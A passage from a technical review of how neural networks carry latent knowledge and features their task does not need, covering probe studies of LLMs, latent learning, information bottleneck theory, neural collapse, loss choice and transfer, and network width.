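| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even the best answer a probability below one half, so a cutoff of one half would exclude every answer on the list. The tie at 0.980 counts against the "True" method, so coarse rounding of the probabilities could make external knowledge look smaller than it is.

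The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

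Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer by hand wherever it was missing from the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

The probe also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers trained it on labelled questions but did not fit the external scores to anything. The probes in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which consistently outperformed the models' own answers, were likewise trained to predict the right option. Some of the gap in both studies may come from this extra training.

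Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe still scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the model's own margin (its score for YES minus its score for NO) did so 89% of the time.

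The model's cut-off was in the wrong place. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 6 and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 3. The ranking is perfect, but the model answers YES to all four because it does so whenever the margin is above zero. A cut-off of 4 would get them all right. In the experiment, fitting this one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on forms of argument that the researchers had not used to fit it. The probe's advantage over the margin also shrank as model size increased. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 98.9% and the margin 98.0%.

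This does not explain the result on facts, because Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, and a bias towards "True" that shifted every answer equally would leave their ranking unchanged. Checking a conclusion against given premises is also a different problem from recalling who made a bus. But Villuri and colleagues show that when a model answers wrongly and a probe succeeds, this is poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers also look at the output probabilities.

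Their controls are another reason for caution. A probe still reached 82% when they removed the premises, because many of the false conclusions sounded implausible on their own. When they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. These models often failed by writing obvious fragments. Short answers to factual questions contain fewer such clues, but a similar check would strengthen the hidden-knowledge result.

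### Recall without looking inside

Outsiders cannot read the activations of the largest commercial models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, rely on behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the fact when given the passage that leads up to it, in at least one of two formats, and knows the fact if it can usually answer all four questions about it without that passage. Two of the questions follow the direction of the original text and two reverse it. For example, if the text names Oasis before the Boardwalk club, where they played their first gig, a direct question names the band and asks for the club, and a reverse question names the club and asks for the band.

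GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 99%, of the facts and know 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, even if recall were no harder than completing the passage.

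The results for reverse questions are more convincing. The models did worse on these than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose from a list. This pattern does not depend on how many successes the definitions require. It suggests that a model can have enough information to recognise an answer and still fail to retrieve it when the question is reversed.

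### Learning a rule without being able to use it

Such failures are central to *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), which takes the term from experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered past food and water in a maze, apparently ignoring them. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. The researchers argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability. A network can usually use what it stores in its weights for the task it was being trained on at the time, but often not for a sufficiently different one.

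Their simplest experiment uses 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps the same 40 input symbols to output symbols. Each training document gives a codebook's name followed by its full definition, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of all the encoded messages but kept them in the definitions.

Suppose codebook 17 turns A into 7, B into 3 and C into 9, and the training messages use A and B but never C. After training, the model can recite the definition, including the entry for C, and can encode new messages made of A and B. It can also encode C if the prompt includes the definition. But when the researchers gave it only the name of the codebook and a message made entirely of symbols that, like C, never appeared in the training messages, its accuracy was close to zero.

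The model had learned to produce 9 after C in a definition, but this did not teach it to produce 9 for C in an encoding task, and nothing else in training pushed it to do so. The model could still recite the entry, so forgetting cannot be the cause. The encoding procedure was not too hard either, because the model performed very well on the same test when the researchers placed the relevant training document in its input, along with some irrelevant ones. If training had not included documents that contained both a definition and a message, accuracy with this help was only about 6%.

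This is consistent with probes often finding information that the task did not require, because a probe supplies part of what the codebook model lacked. The probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations corresponds to the property, whereas the codebook model had to connect a stored definition to a new task with no examples of that connection. Othello-GPT had to track the board to predict moves, so its knowledge of the board is hardly latent in the sense that the rats' knowledge was. The factual probe only has to score a candidate answer it is given. Calderon and colleagues found that recognising an answer is easier than producing it for reversed facts, the same cases in which Lampinen and colleagues find failures.

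Both results can hold, but the experiments don't require the broader claim in *Latent learning* that AI learns information only insofar as it is relevant to the current task. The codebook model could recite the unused entries, so it had learned them.

The researchers also limit their claim to one kind of generalisation that present networks do badly, and say that networks can generalise well in other ways. In another of their datasets, their ordinary model did fairly well on reversed facts when strong associations pointed to the answer, for example because similar animals had similar features. They also discuss an experiment in which a model was trained on separate documents stating that the "Pangolin" chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. The researchers suspect that a chain of associations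 was enough, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. They also trained their own models from scratch on artificial data, and a model with far more varied training might encounter more of the connections it needs.

### Skills that developers did not aim for

A skill that developers did not target is harder to study than a fact, because it is seldom clear what would count as not having trained for it. The ability to attack software, for example, could plausibly come with general coding ability, since finding a flaw to exploit it involves much the same reading of code as finding it to fix it. A developer's claim that this happened is its own account of its aims and training. Even if the developer did not aim for the skill, the text-prediction objective would have rewarded it, as with chess, if the training text contained examples of it.

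Outsiders would need the training data to check for such examples. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of the gap between what models encode and what they express rarely check what the models saw in training. Smaller experiments can control what the models see. Lampinen and colleagues cite work in which models trained on a function's code, without examples of its use, could afterwards execute the function, at least to some degree.

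### Did the test teach the skill?

To show that a capability was latent, a researcher has to rule out that the test supplied it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer, which corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on longer answers. But the token itself can carry information, since "Mar" would help anyone name a planet. The researchers therefore also compared correct beginnings with incorrect ones for the same type of answer, to which the model had assigned the same probability. Models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, which is better evidence that they already encoded something about the answer.

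How much the test could have taught the model also matters. In the logic experiment, Villuri and colleagues changed one number, and one number cannot contain the rules of logic. They got almost the same accuracy, about 82%, by showing the model four worked examples. The share of pairs of conclusions it ranked correctly rose only from 88.0% to 89.3%, whereas one would expect a much larger gain if the examples had taught it to reason. Meanwhile, the margins moved to the correct side of the cut-off. The examples mostly changed how the model turned its existing scores into answers.

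Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any cut-off achieved. The gain may come from new computation, in which case the answer was not in the model before it started writing. Calderon and colleagues switch reasoning off when they measure encoding, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored.

Further training is the hardest case, because a model that learns a skill from a few examples may have had most of the skill already, or may be good at learning. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026), a philosophical paper that discusses Othello-GPT, illustrates the distinction with two route planners that have the same map and answer every question about it identically. Only one of them can draw a new map from reports about a new area. Questions about the old map would not reveal this difference, so using a representation well is not evidence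 of being able to acquire another. Conversely, a model that acquires skills quickly need not have had a particular skill beforehand. The same doubt arises when a model quickly relearns something after unlearning.

A gain over random weights may reflect a general advantage rather than knowledge of the particular skill. A better control is an invented skill of the same form and difficulty, which the model cannot have met before, much as random tags serve as a control for probes. In the codebook experiment, for example, one could briefly train the model to encode ten of the symbols it had seen only in a codebook's definition, and do the same with a newly invented codebook. If it could then encode the remaining unused symbols from the old codebook but not those from the new one, the answers would have to come from the definition it had learned earlier rather than from the brief training.

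## Why training for one task produces features for others

There are two reasons a trained network can contain a feature that its task does not require. The feature may be left over, because the untrained network already passed on some information from the input and training never removed it. Or training may have built the feature because it also helps with the task. Compression might remove leftover information without hurting performance on the task, but removing a feature that helps with the task should reduce accuracy.

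### What training leaves alone

A small linear network shows how information can be left over. It computes

f(x) = aᵀWx.

The weights W turn the input x into a hidden layer of 100 units, Wx, and the 100 weights in a turn that layer into a single number. Suppose that a is fixed and training changes only W. If y is the right answer and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

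(f(x) − y) a xᵀ.

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from W. Every column of the matrix is a multiple of a, so the step can change the hidden layer only along a. For any direction u at right angles to a (uᵀa = 0), training therefore leaves uᵀW unchanged. A space of 100 dimensions has 99 independent directions at right angles to a, and along all of them the hidden layer still computes the random weighted sums of the input that it started with.

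With two units and a = (1, 1), training adds the same amount to both units' weights. If their weights on some input start at 0.3 and −0.5 and training adds 0.2 to each, they end at 0.5 and −0.3. The sum of the two weights, which determines the output, goes from −0.2 to 0.2, but their difference stays at 0.8.

A probe can use whatever information these untouched directions contain. If the input had 99 numbers or fewer, 99 random sums would almost certainly be enough to reconstruct it. They would be too few to reconstruct a face image of 7,500 numbers, but they could still reveal something about it, such as how bright it is.

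In this example, wider layers keep more of their initial directions. A layer of 10 units would keep 9, and a layer of 600 would keep 599. This may be why Ravichander and colleagues could detect the irrelevant letter c more accurately in larger networks.

Weight decay, which developers commonly add to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, it multiplies the weight directions that training doesn't otherwise change by (1 − ηλ)<sup>t</sup> over t steps. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.0005, about 37% of their original size remains after 20,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. A probe with perfectly precise numbers could still recover the shrunken signal by using larger weights, but in practice, rounding, noise or a penalty on the probe's weights could make it unreadable.

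Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, prove a similar result for linear networks in which every layer learns. If the network has r outputs, training changes only a 2r-dimensional part of each hidden layer's weights. The rest keeps its initial directions and shrinks at the rate above. With one output and 100 units per layer, that leaves 98 directions. The proof assumes that the hidden layers are as wide as the input, that the input values are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and that the initial weights form scaled orthogonal matrices, which stretch all directions equally. A follow-up, *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024), allows each layer to start at a different scale. If the initial weights are tiny, little remains in these directions to read.

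Yaras and colleagues use their result to build much smaller linear networks that learn in nearly the same way as the wide ones. These smaller networks would lack most of the leftover directions, so in this idealised setting compression could remove latent information with almost no loss in task performance.

Unlike the linear example, most networks use nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Which units are on depends on the input, so the gradients for different inputs point in different directions, and together they can change the whole layer. The optimiser also matters. Song and Shmatikov used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates need not lie along a. Finally, a linear network can only compute weighted sums of its input, so it cannot build nonlinear features.

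Even so, nonlinear networks contain a good deal of readable information before any training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested this with images of a large letter made of many small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier, could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. With images of coloured, textured shapes, the probe could identify colour perfectly.

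Training networks to recognise one property of the images usually made the other properties harder to read than in the untrained network, though accuracy remained above chance. Training thus reduced the leftover information, whereas in the linear example without weight decay that information would have stayed intact.

### What training builds

Networks trained for different tasks on the same kind of data may need some of the same features. Song and Shmatikov compared their gender classifiers with networks trained to recognise race or identity, using a similarity score that is high when two networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. The early layers were very similar, and became so very early in training. On FaceScrub, where the other task was identity, even the later layers were similar.

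This fits the idea that most face tasks need the same low-level features, but similarity can have other causes. Hermann and Lampinen used a related score and found an average similarity of 0.62 between two untrained networks. Their trained networks were also more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on a different property. So some of the similarity between the face networks may come from their shared design.

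Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a two-way classification task can produce features general enough to identify people partly because the training data are complex. They cite theoretical work in which over-parameterised networks favour simple solutions when each class consists of only a few distinct groups of examples. If all the training images of women showed the same five people, a network could classify them using a few details of their faces. With hundreds of people in each class, it would need features that apply to faces in general, and such features also help to distinguish races and individuals.

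Researchers trained one gender classifier on faces of 50 people and another on faces of 500, with the same number of images and the same settings. The representations of the 50-person network stayed closer to those of the randomly initialised network, so the more varied data evidently changed the network more.

But this does not show that the changes made race or identity easier to read. Untrained networks already contain readable features, so a network that stays close to its starting point might leak just as much. A better test would train the same probe on both classifiers and on an untrained copy. If the conjecture is right, identity should be easiest to read from the classifier trained on 500 people.

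### When a skill depends on simpler skills

A harder task may require a network to learn simpler skills first. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies this with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input has m control bits followed by n task bits. Each control bit has its own non-overlapping set of k task bits. The correct answer is the parity of all the task bits belonging to control bits that are on.

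Suppose there are two control bits. The first selects task bits 1 and 2, and the second selects task bits 3 and 4. If the task bits are 1001 and only the first control bit is on, the network must find the parity of 1 and 0, which is 1. If both are on, it must find the parity of all four bits, which is 0. An input with one control bit on is atomic, and an input with several on is composite.

The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits for each control bit. The composite task was to find the parity of all 16 relevant bits. The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on either composite examples alone or an equal mixture of composite examples and the four kinds of atomic example.

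When trained on the mixture, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on composite examples alone learned it within 2 billion samples. Only a fifth of the mixture was composite, so a shortage of composite examples does not explain these failures.

Parity is difficult to learn because partial progress doesn't improve predictions. Knowing 15 of the 16 relevant bits is no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four atomic tasks can compute each group's parity in its first hidden layer and combine the four results in its second. The effect of depth supports this explanation. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from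 the mixture, and much more slowly. Those 19 still learned faster than networks trained on composite examples alone, so combining results across layers cannot be the whole benefit.

For a developer who wants only the composite skill, the atomic skills are extra. The network learns them during the broad training that makes the composite skill learnable, and it keeps them unless something removes them, such as the pruning that Michaud and colleagues also tried. The training data contained labelled examples of the atomic skills, so they are latent only relative to the developer's aim, like chess in a language model. When the data contained only composite examples, the networks failed to learn the composite task at all, so the experiment does not show that training on a narrow task produces its component skills.

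Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say they don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that developers can train many specialised systems, such as those for driving cars, on narrow data. Parity is an extreme case, since a network gets some reward for partial progress on most real skills.

### Easy features that suppress hard ones

Training can also prevent a network from learning useful features. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which either of two properties perfectly predicted the label. For example, every triangle might be red and every square blue. After training, one property was always much easier to read from the network than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, the same order as before training.

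The losing property sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. When a second property predicted the label only some of the time, it was no easier to read than in the untrained network until the two properties matched in about 90% of images.

Another experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. The first 16 bits of each 32-bit input contained an easy feature that a weighted sum could detect. The other 16 contained a hard feature that depended on whether bits differed from each other, which no weighted sum can compute. The network relied mainly on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. A plausible reason is that learning the easy feature removes much of the error that would otherwise drive the network to learn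 the hard one.

Hermann and Lampinen could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Yet a probe could recover a single bit from either half of the input with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature in that half was useless for the task. The network kept some raw input it didn't need, but combined the bits into the hard feature only when this helped with the task. These were small networks trained on 256 examples, and larger datasets might leave more room for hard features. Still, the result suggests that simple, visible properties are the most likely to remain when the task doesn't need them, while latent skills that take substantial computation should depend much more on whether they helped during training.

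### Does training compress away the input?

A stronger claim is that networks generally discard whatever their task does not need. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information bottleneck theory, hidden layers first go through a fitting phase, in which they gain information about both the input and the answer. In a much longer compression phase, they then lose information about the input that does not help predict the answer. According to the theory, this compression results from the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and it makes networks perform well on new data. If the theory were generally right, latent features would mostly be a sign of unfinished training.

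Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argue that the compression phase largely reflects how researchers measured information. If a network adds no noise and its activations can take any value, the mutual information between input and activations is generally infinite. To get a finite number, researchers sort the activations into bins, which the network does not do.

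The original experiments used tanh units, whose outputs flatten out near −1 and 1, and sorted those outputs into 30 equal bins. With a weight of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give outputs of about 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. With a weight of 10, both outputs are almost exactly 1 and fall in the same bin. The measured information therefore drops as training makes the weights larger, although the two outputs still differ slightly.

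When Saxe and colleagues replaced the tanh units with ReLUs, which do not flatten out for large positive inputs, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. Tanh networks compressed even when every step used all the training data, so the randomness of small batches was not the main cause. They also found that compression and good performance on new data could each occur without the other.

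But they did find that when only some parts of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant parts during training, while their total information about the input increased. The loss happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase. This result agrees with the partial suppression that Hermann and Lampinen observed.

Later studies disagree about how common compression is. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the measurement to each network's activations and found compression even in networks without units that flatten out. The amount varied widely between random initialisations. Penalising large weights increased compression significantly, as the linear example would suggest, and only compression in the last layer was associated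 with better performance on new data. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh units. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent.

Some of what looks like compression may also have little to do with the task. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a 10-unit layer on top of a fixed random network. Within about ten epochs (passes through the training data), networks with different settings had begun to converge on similar representations, even when the researchers scrambled the targets. The representations later became better at predicting their own future, but only with the real targets. The network is small, and these measures differ from measures of information about the input, but scrambled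 targets would be a useful control for other studies of compression.

### One point for each class

The clearest case of a network discarding information comes late in the training of classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, usually for 350 epochs, and continued after the networks classified essentially all of their training examples correctly. In the last layer before the classifier, the representations of each class's training images moved towards a single point, the class mean. The class means moved as far apart as possible, at equal angles from one another. The researchers call this neural collapse.

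If collapse were complete in a gender classifier, the last layer would map every input to one of two points, one for each answer. A probe on that layer could then learn nothing about race or identity beyond what the predicted gender reveals. In practice collapse is approximate, and a sensitive probe might still detect the small differences within each class.

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, whereas the probes for race and identity succeeded on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that when a ResNet-18 collapsed on its training images, the same collapse did not occur on CIFAR-10 test images. Song and Shmatikov also trained their ordinary classifiers for only 30 epochs, so these may have been far from collapse even on the training images.

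Researchers disagree about whether collapse is good for the network. Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images improved during collapse. The 2022 paper describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new images and worse transfer to other tasks.

### Better on the task, worse on other tasks

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, show how much a network's training loss affects what a probe can find. They trained ResNet-50 networks, a common design for image recognition, on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its last hidden layer for eight other datasets. They also measured class separation,

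R² = 1 − d<sub>within</sub> / d<sub>total</sub>,

where d<sub>within</sub> is the average distance between the representations of two images in the same class, and d<sub>total</sub> is the average over all classes. The distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. R² would be 1 if every class had collapsed to its own direction. Here are results for six of the losses, with accuracies in per cent. The last two columns are for recognising models of car.

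| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen network | Cars, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (standard) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

The standard loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93. Pulling images of the same class together seems to discard differences among them that another task could use.

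An experiment with the cosine softmax loss shows the effect of class separation when ImageNet accuracy is unchanged. Raising the temperature setting from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. A network's accuracy on its own task is therefore a poor guide to how useful its features are for other tasks.

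Highly separated features were better for relearning the original classes from a limited number of examples. They also hurt performance little on a dataset of cats and dogs, where 25 of the 37 breeds were ImageNet classes. The networks mainly lost the detail needed to make new distinctions.

Fine-tuning almost erased the differences. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss used in the original training. Networks trained with different losses had similar representations except in roughly the last third of their layers, which fine-tuning changes substantially. A failed probe on the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network would be a poor starting point for the new task. Kornblith and colleagues tested only supervised image classifiers of moderate size, and suggest that larger datasets with more varied labels might reduce the conflict between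 accuracy and transfer.

### Where latent features should survive

Latent features should be easiest to find in early layers, especially after short training with little weight decay. They should be scarcest in the last layer of a classifier that kept training long after it had fit its examples, or that used a loss which pulls examples of each class together. Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on the feature. Race is partly visible as skin colour, and colour could be read perfectly from untrained networks, so some of the race signal in the gender classifiers was probably left over from the input. Recognising identity takes more than average colour, so training is more likely to have produced that feature.

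Large language models are unlikely to collapse as these classifiers do. Most have far too little capacity to fit their training text exactly, so they never reach the phase of training in which Papyan and colleagues observed collapse. Their objective also rewards a much wider range of features than classification does.

Adding parameters could either increase or reduce the features available for other tasks. Training leaves more of a wider layer's initial directions unchanged, and the layer has room for more features built during training. But spare parameters also let the network fit every training example, after which collapse can begin. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists over-parameterisation among the conditions that researchers have linked to collapse. A larger classifier could therefore have richer early layers, even though less information can be read from its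 last layer.

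## What a larger network learns that a smaller one does not

A larger network usually does its task better, so its features may well be better too. Comparing a small and a large network is more informative about latent features when both reach the same accuracy, because whatever extra the large one contains was not needed for that accuracy.

In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the size of the last hidden layer, which had 20 units in one and 2,048 in the other. Both classified 99.0% of new digits correctly.

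The researchers drew an activation atlas to see what else the layer recorded. They ran the training images through the network, placed the layer's vectors on a flat map so that similar vectors lay close together, and averaged the vectors within each cell of a grid. For each average, they adjusted an image until it produced a similar vector. The atlas shows which kinds of image the layer separates.

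Both maps had a cluster for each of the ten digits, but only the wide network's clusters contained smaller ones for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossing line. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar difference. A network of width 64 scored 83% and one of width 2,048 scored 82%, but only the wide one separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced.

An atlas flattens 20 dimensions to two, which may hide a small difference in style that a probe would find. A stronger test is whether the layer helps with a new task.

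### A new task with the encoder frozen

Gilboa and Gur-Ari shifted MNIST digits sideways by each of the 28 possible distances, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the other. They trained networks to identify the shift, then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new linear classifier to identify the digit. Accuracy on the digit rose steeply with width, even though width hardly affected accuracy on the shift.

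Two features of the design make this hard to interpret. The researchers kept the total number of weights roughly constant by making the narrow networks deeper, so they compared one hidden layer of 2,000 units with 20 hidden layers of 250, and each extra layer can lose information about the digit. The narrow layers were also a bottleneck, because an image has 784 pixels and a layer with fewer units than that generally cannot pass them all on. Accuracy on the digit rose quickly up to a width of 784 and slowly after that. At 784, using the network's features was no more accurate than applying a linear classifier to the raw pixels. The steep part of the curve therefore shows narrow networks losing information that the image contained.

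The bottleneck cannot explain the slower gain above 784 units, and training may not explain it either, because even a random layer of 2,000 ReLU units gives a linear classifier nonlinear combinations of pixels to work with. Gilboa and Gur-Ari's atlas of an untrained network showed no clusters, but they did not report how well such a network's features served the new task. They also note that activations in extremely wide networks may hardly change during training, in which case much of what a wide layer holds would come from its initialisation.

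Their second transfer test is cleaner because they changed the width of the last hidden layer while keeping the depth fixed. They used 7,500 images of aquatic mammals, fish and flowers from CIFAR-100, which has both broad and fine labels. They trained the networks on the three broad classes, then trained a new classifier on the frozen features to identify 15 finer ones, such as beaver and dolphin. As width increased, accuracy on the broad classes again stayed about the same, but accuracy on the fine ones rose. The bottleneck could still explain this gain, as could the extra weights that a wider layer gives the new classifier.

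The length of training may also matter. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained on MNIST for only 10 epochs, far fewer than Papyan and colleagues used when they observed neural collapse. If the wide network had trained long enough to collapse, the closed and open 4s in its training set would have ended up at nearly the same point.

### Capacity that adds little

Extra units and layers do not always hold extra features. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) compared the layers of image classifiers of many sizes using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This score is close to 1 when the same pairs of images have similar representations in both layers. In the largest networks, a long run of successive layers had almost the same representation, which the researchers call a block structure. It appeared in networks that were large relative to their training data,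 including narrower networks trained on fewer images.

Within the block, one direction accounted for most of the variation between images, and each layer passed it on to the next. Probes for the task's own classes were only slightly more accurate at the end of the block than at the start, and the researchers could delete some of the block's layers with little effect on the network's accuracy. A heavily over-parameterised network can therefore use part of its capacity to repeat what earlier layers have already computed.

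The same study helps to interpret the shifted-digit experiment, which exchanged width for depth. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers of twice the width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tended to get different images wrong, and they differed much more than two groups of the same design did. On ImageNet, wide and deep networks differed in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about 50. But the differences were small. Wide networks scored 74.9% on structures and geological formations, against 74.6% for deep ones, while deep networks scored 72.4% on consumer goods, against 72.1% for wide ones. Depth evidently has some effect of its own, and none of these comparisons was as extreme as one layer against 20.

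Other experiments suggest that beyond a certain width, widening a network further hardly changes the features it learns. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) scaled the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of every width would keep learning features. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, which each network saw once, networks with 128 or more channels per layer had nearly the same loss, predictions and internal representations throughout training. The width needed was about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for predicting text from Wikipedia. Narrower networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Averaging the predictions of many narrow networks helped, but one wide network still did better.

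This looks like a conflict with Gilboa and Gur-Ari, who found extra structure at a width of 2,048. One difference is that their networks saw the same images many times. Vyas and colleagues also found larger gaps between widths when they repeated the data. Another possible reason is that CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which a representation varies most. Take two networks that share one direction with a variance of 10, and let each also have a direction of its own with a variance of 1. Their CKA is

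10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99,

although half of their directions have nothing in common. A network could have a weak feature that another lacks and still look nearly identical to it. The matching predictions do show that any such features made little difference to the original task.

### Rebuilding one network's features from another's

Duzgun and colleagues use a more direct measure. To find out whether network A contains the features of network B, they try to predict each unit in B's last hidden layer with a weighted sum of the units in A's. If R²<sub>j</sub> is the share of unit j's variation that the prediction reproduces, the feature span error is

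FSE(A → B) = average over all units j in B of (1 − R²<sub>j</sub>).

An error of 0 means A's features are enough to rebuild B's completely. If B had two units, and A reproduced 98% of the variation in one and 80% in the other, the error would be (0.02 + 0.20)/2 = 0.11. The error from B to A could be quite different.

A narrow network has fewer units than a wide one and would usually do worse in this comparison for that reason alone. Duzgun and colleagues therefore trained many narrow networks from different random starts, enough to match the wide network's total number of weights, and pooled their units. With ResNet-18 at a sixteenth of its width, this took 254 networks, which together had about 16 times as many last-layer units as the wide one. If each narrow network had learned its own small selection of the wide network's features, the pool should contain nearly all of them.

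The table below shows the results for CIFAR-10. The first row shows how well one full-width network rebuilds another that started from different weights, which is about the best one could expect from any network.

| Width | Networks in the pool | Training accuracy of one network (%) | Test accuracy of one network (%) | Error in rebuilding the full-width features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 99.99 | 95.29 | 0.024 |
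| 1/2 | 4 | 99.98 | 94.56 | 0.020 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 99.81 | 92.72 | 0.033 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 96.12 | 89.30 | 0.097 |
| 1/16 | 254 | 86.81 | 84.30 | 0.189 |

Pools of half-width networks rebuilt the wide features as well as another wide network did, but pools of very narrow ones missed a substantial part of them. Duzgun and colleagues also repeated the comparison on untrained networks, a control that the transfer tests on frozen encoders lacked. Pools of untrained narrow networks rebuilt the features of an untrained wide network well at every width, so the gap after training must come from what the networks learned.

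The wide network could not fully rebuild the features of the narrowest networks either. To test whether what each kind of network lacked was useful, the researchers subtracted the rebuilt part of each feature, leaving what they call the residual. Adding the wide network's residual to the pool of narrow networks raised the pool's accuracy, and the gain was larger when the networks were narrower. Adding the narrow networks' residual to the wide network did not improve accuracy. A linear classifier using only the wide ResNet's residual reached 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes, compared with 28.7% using the features of an untrained wide network. A classifier using only the narrow networks' residual reached 17.8%, below the 34.3% from an untrained pool.

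The researchers tested the residuals only on the original task. A feature that does not help distinguish CIFAR-10's ten classes might still reveal the colour of a car, so the experiments do not show which kind of network has more latent features, in the sense of features its task does not need.

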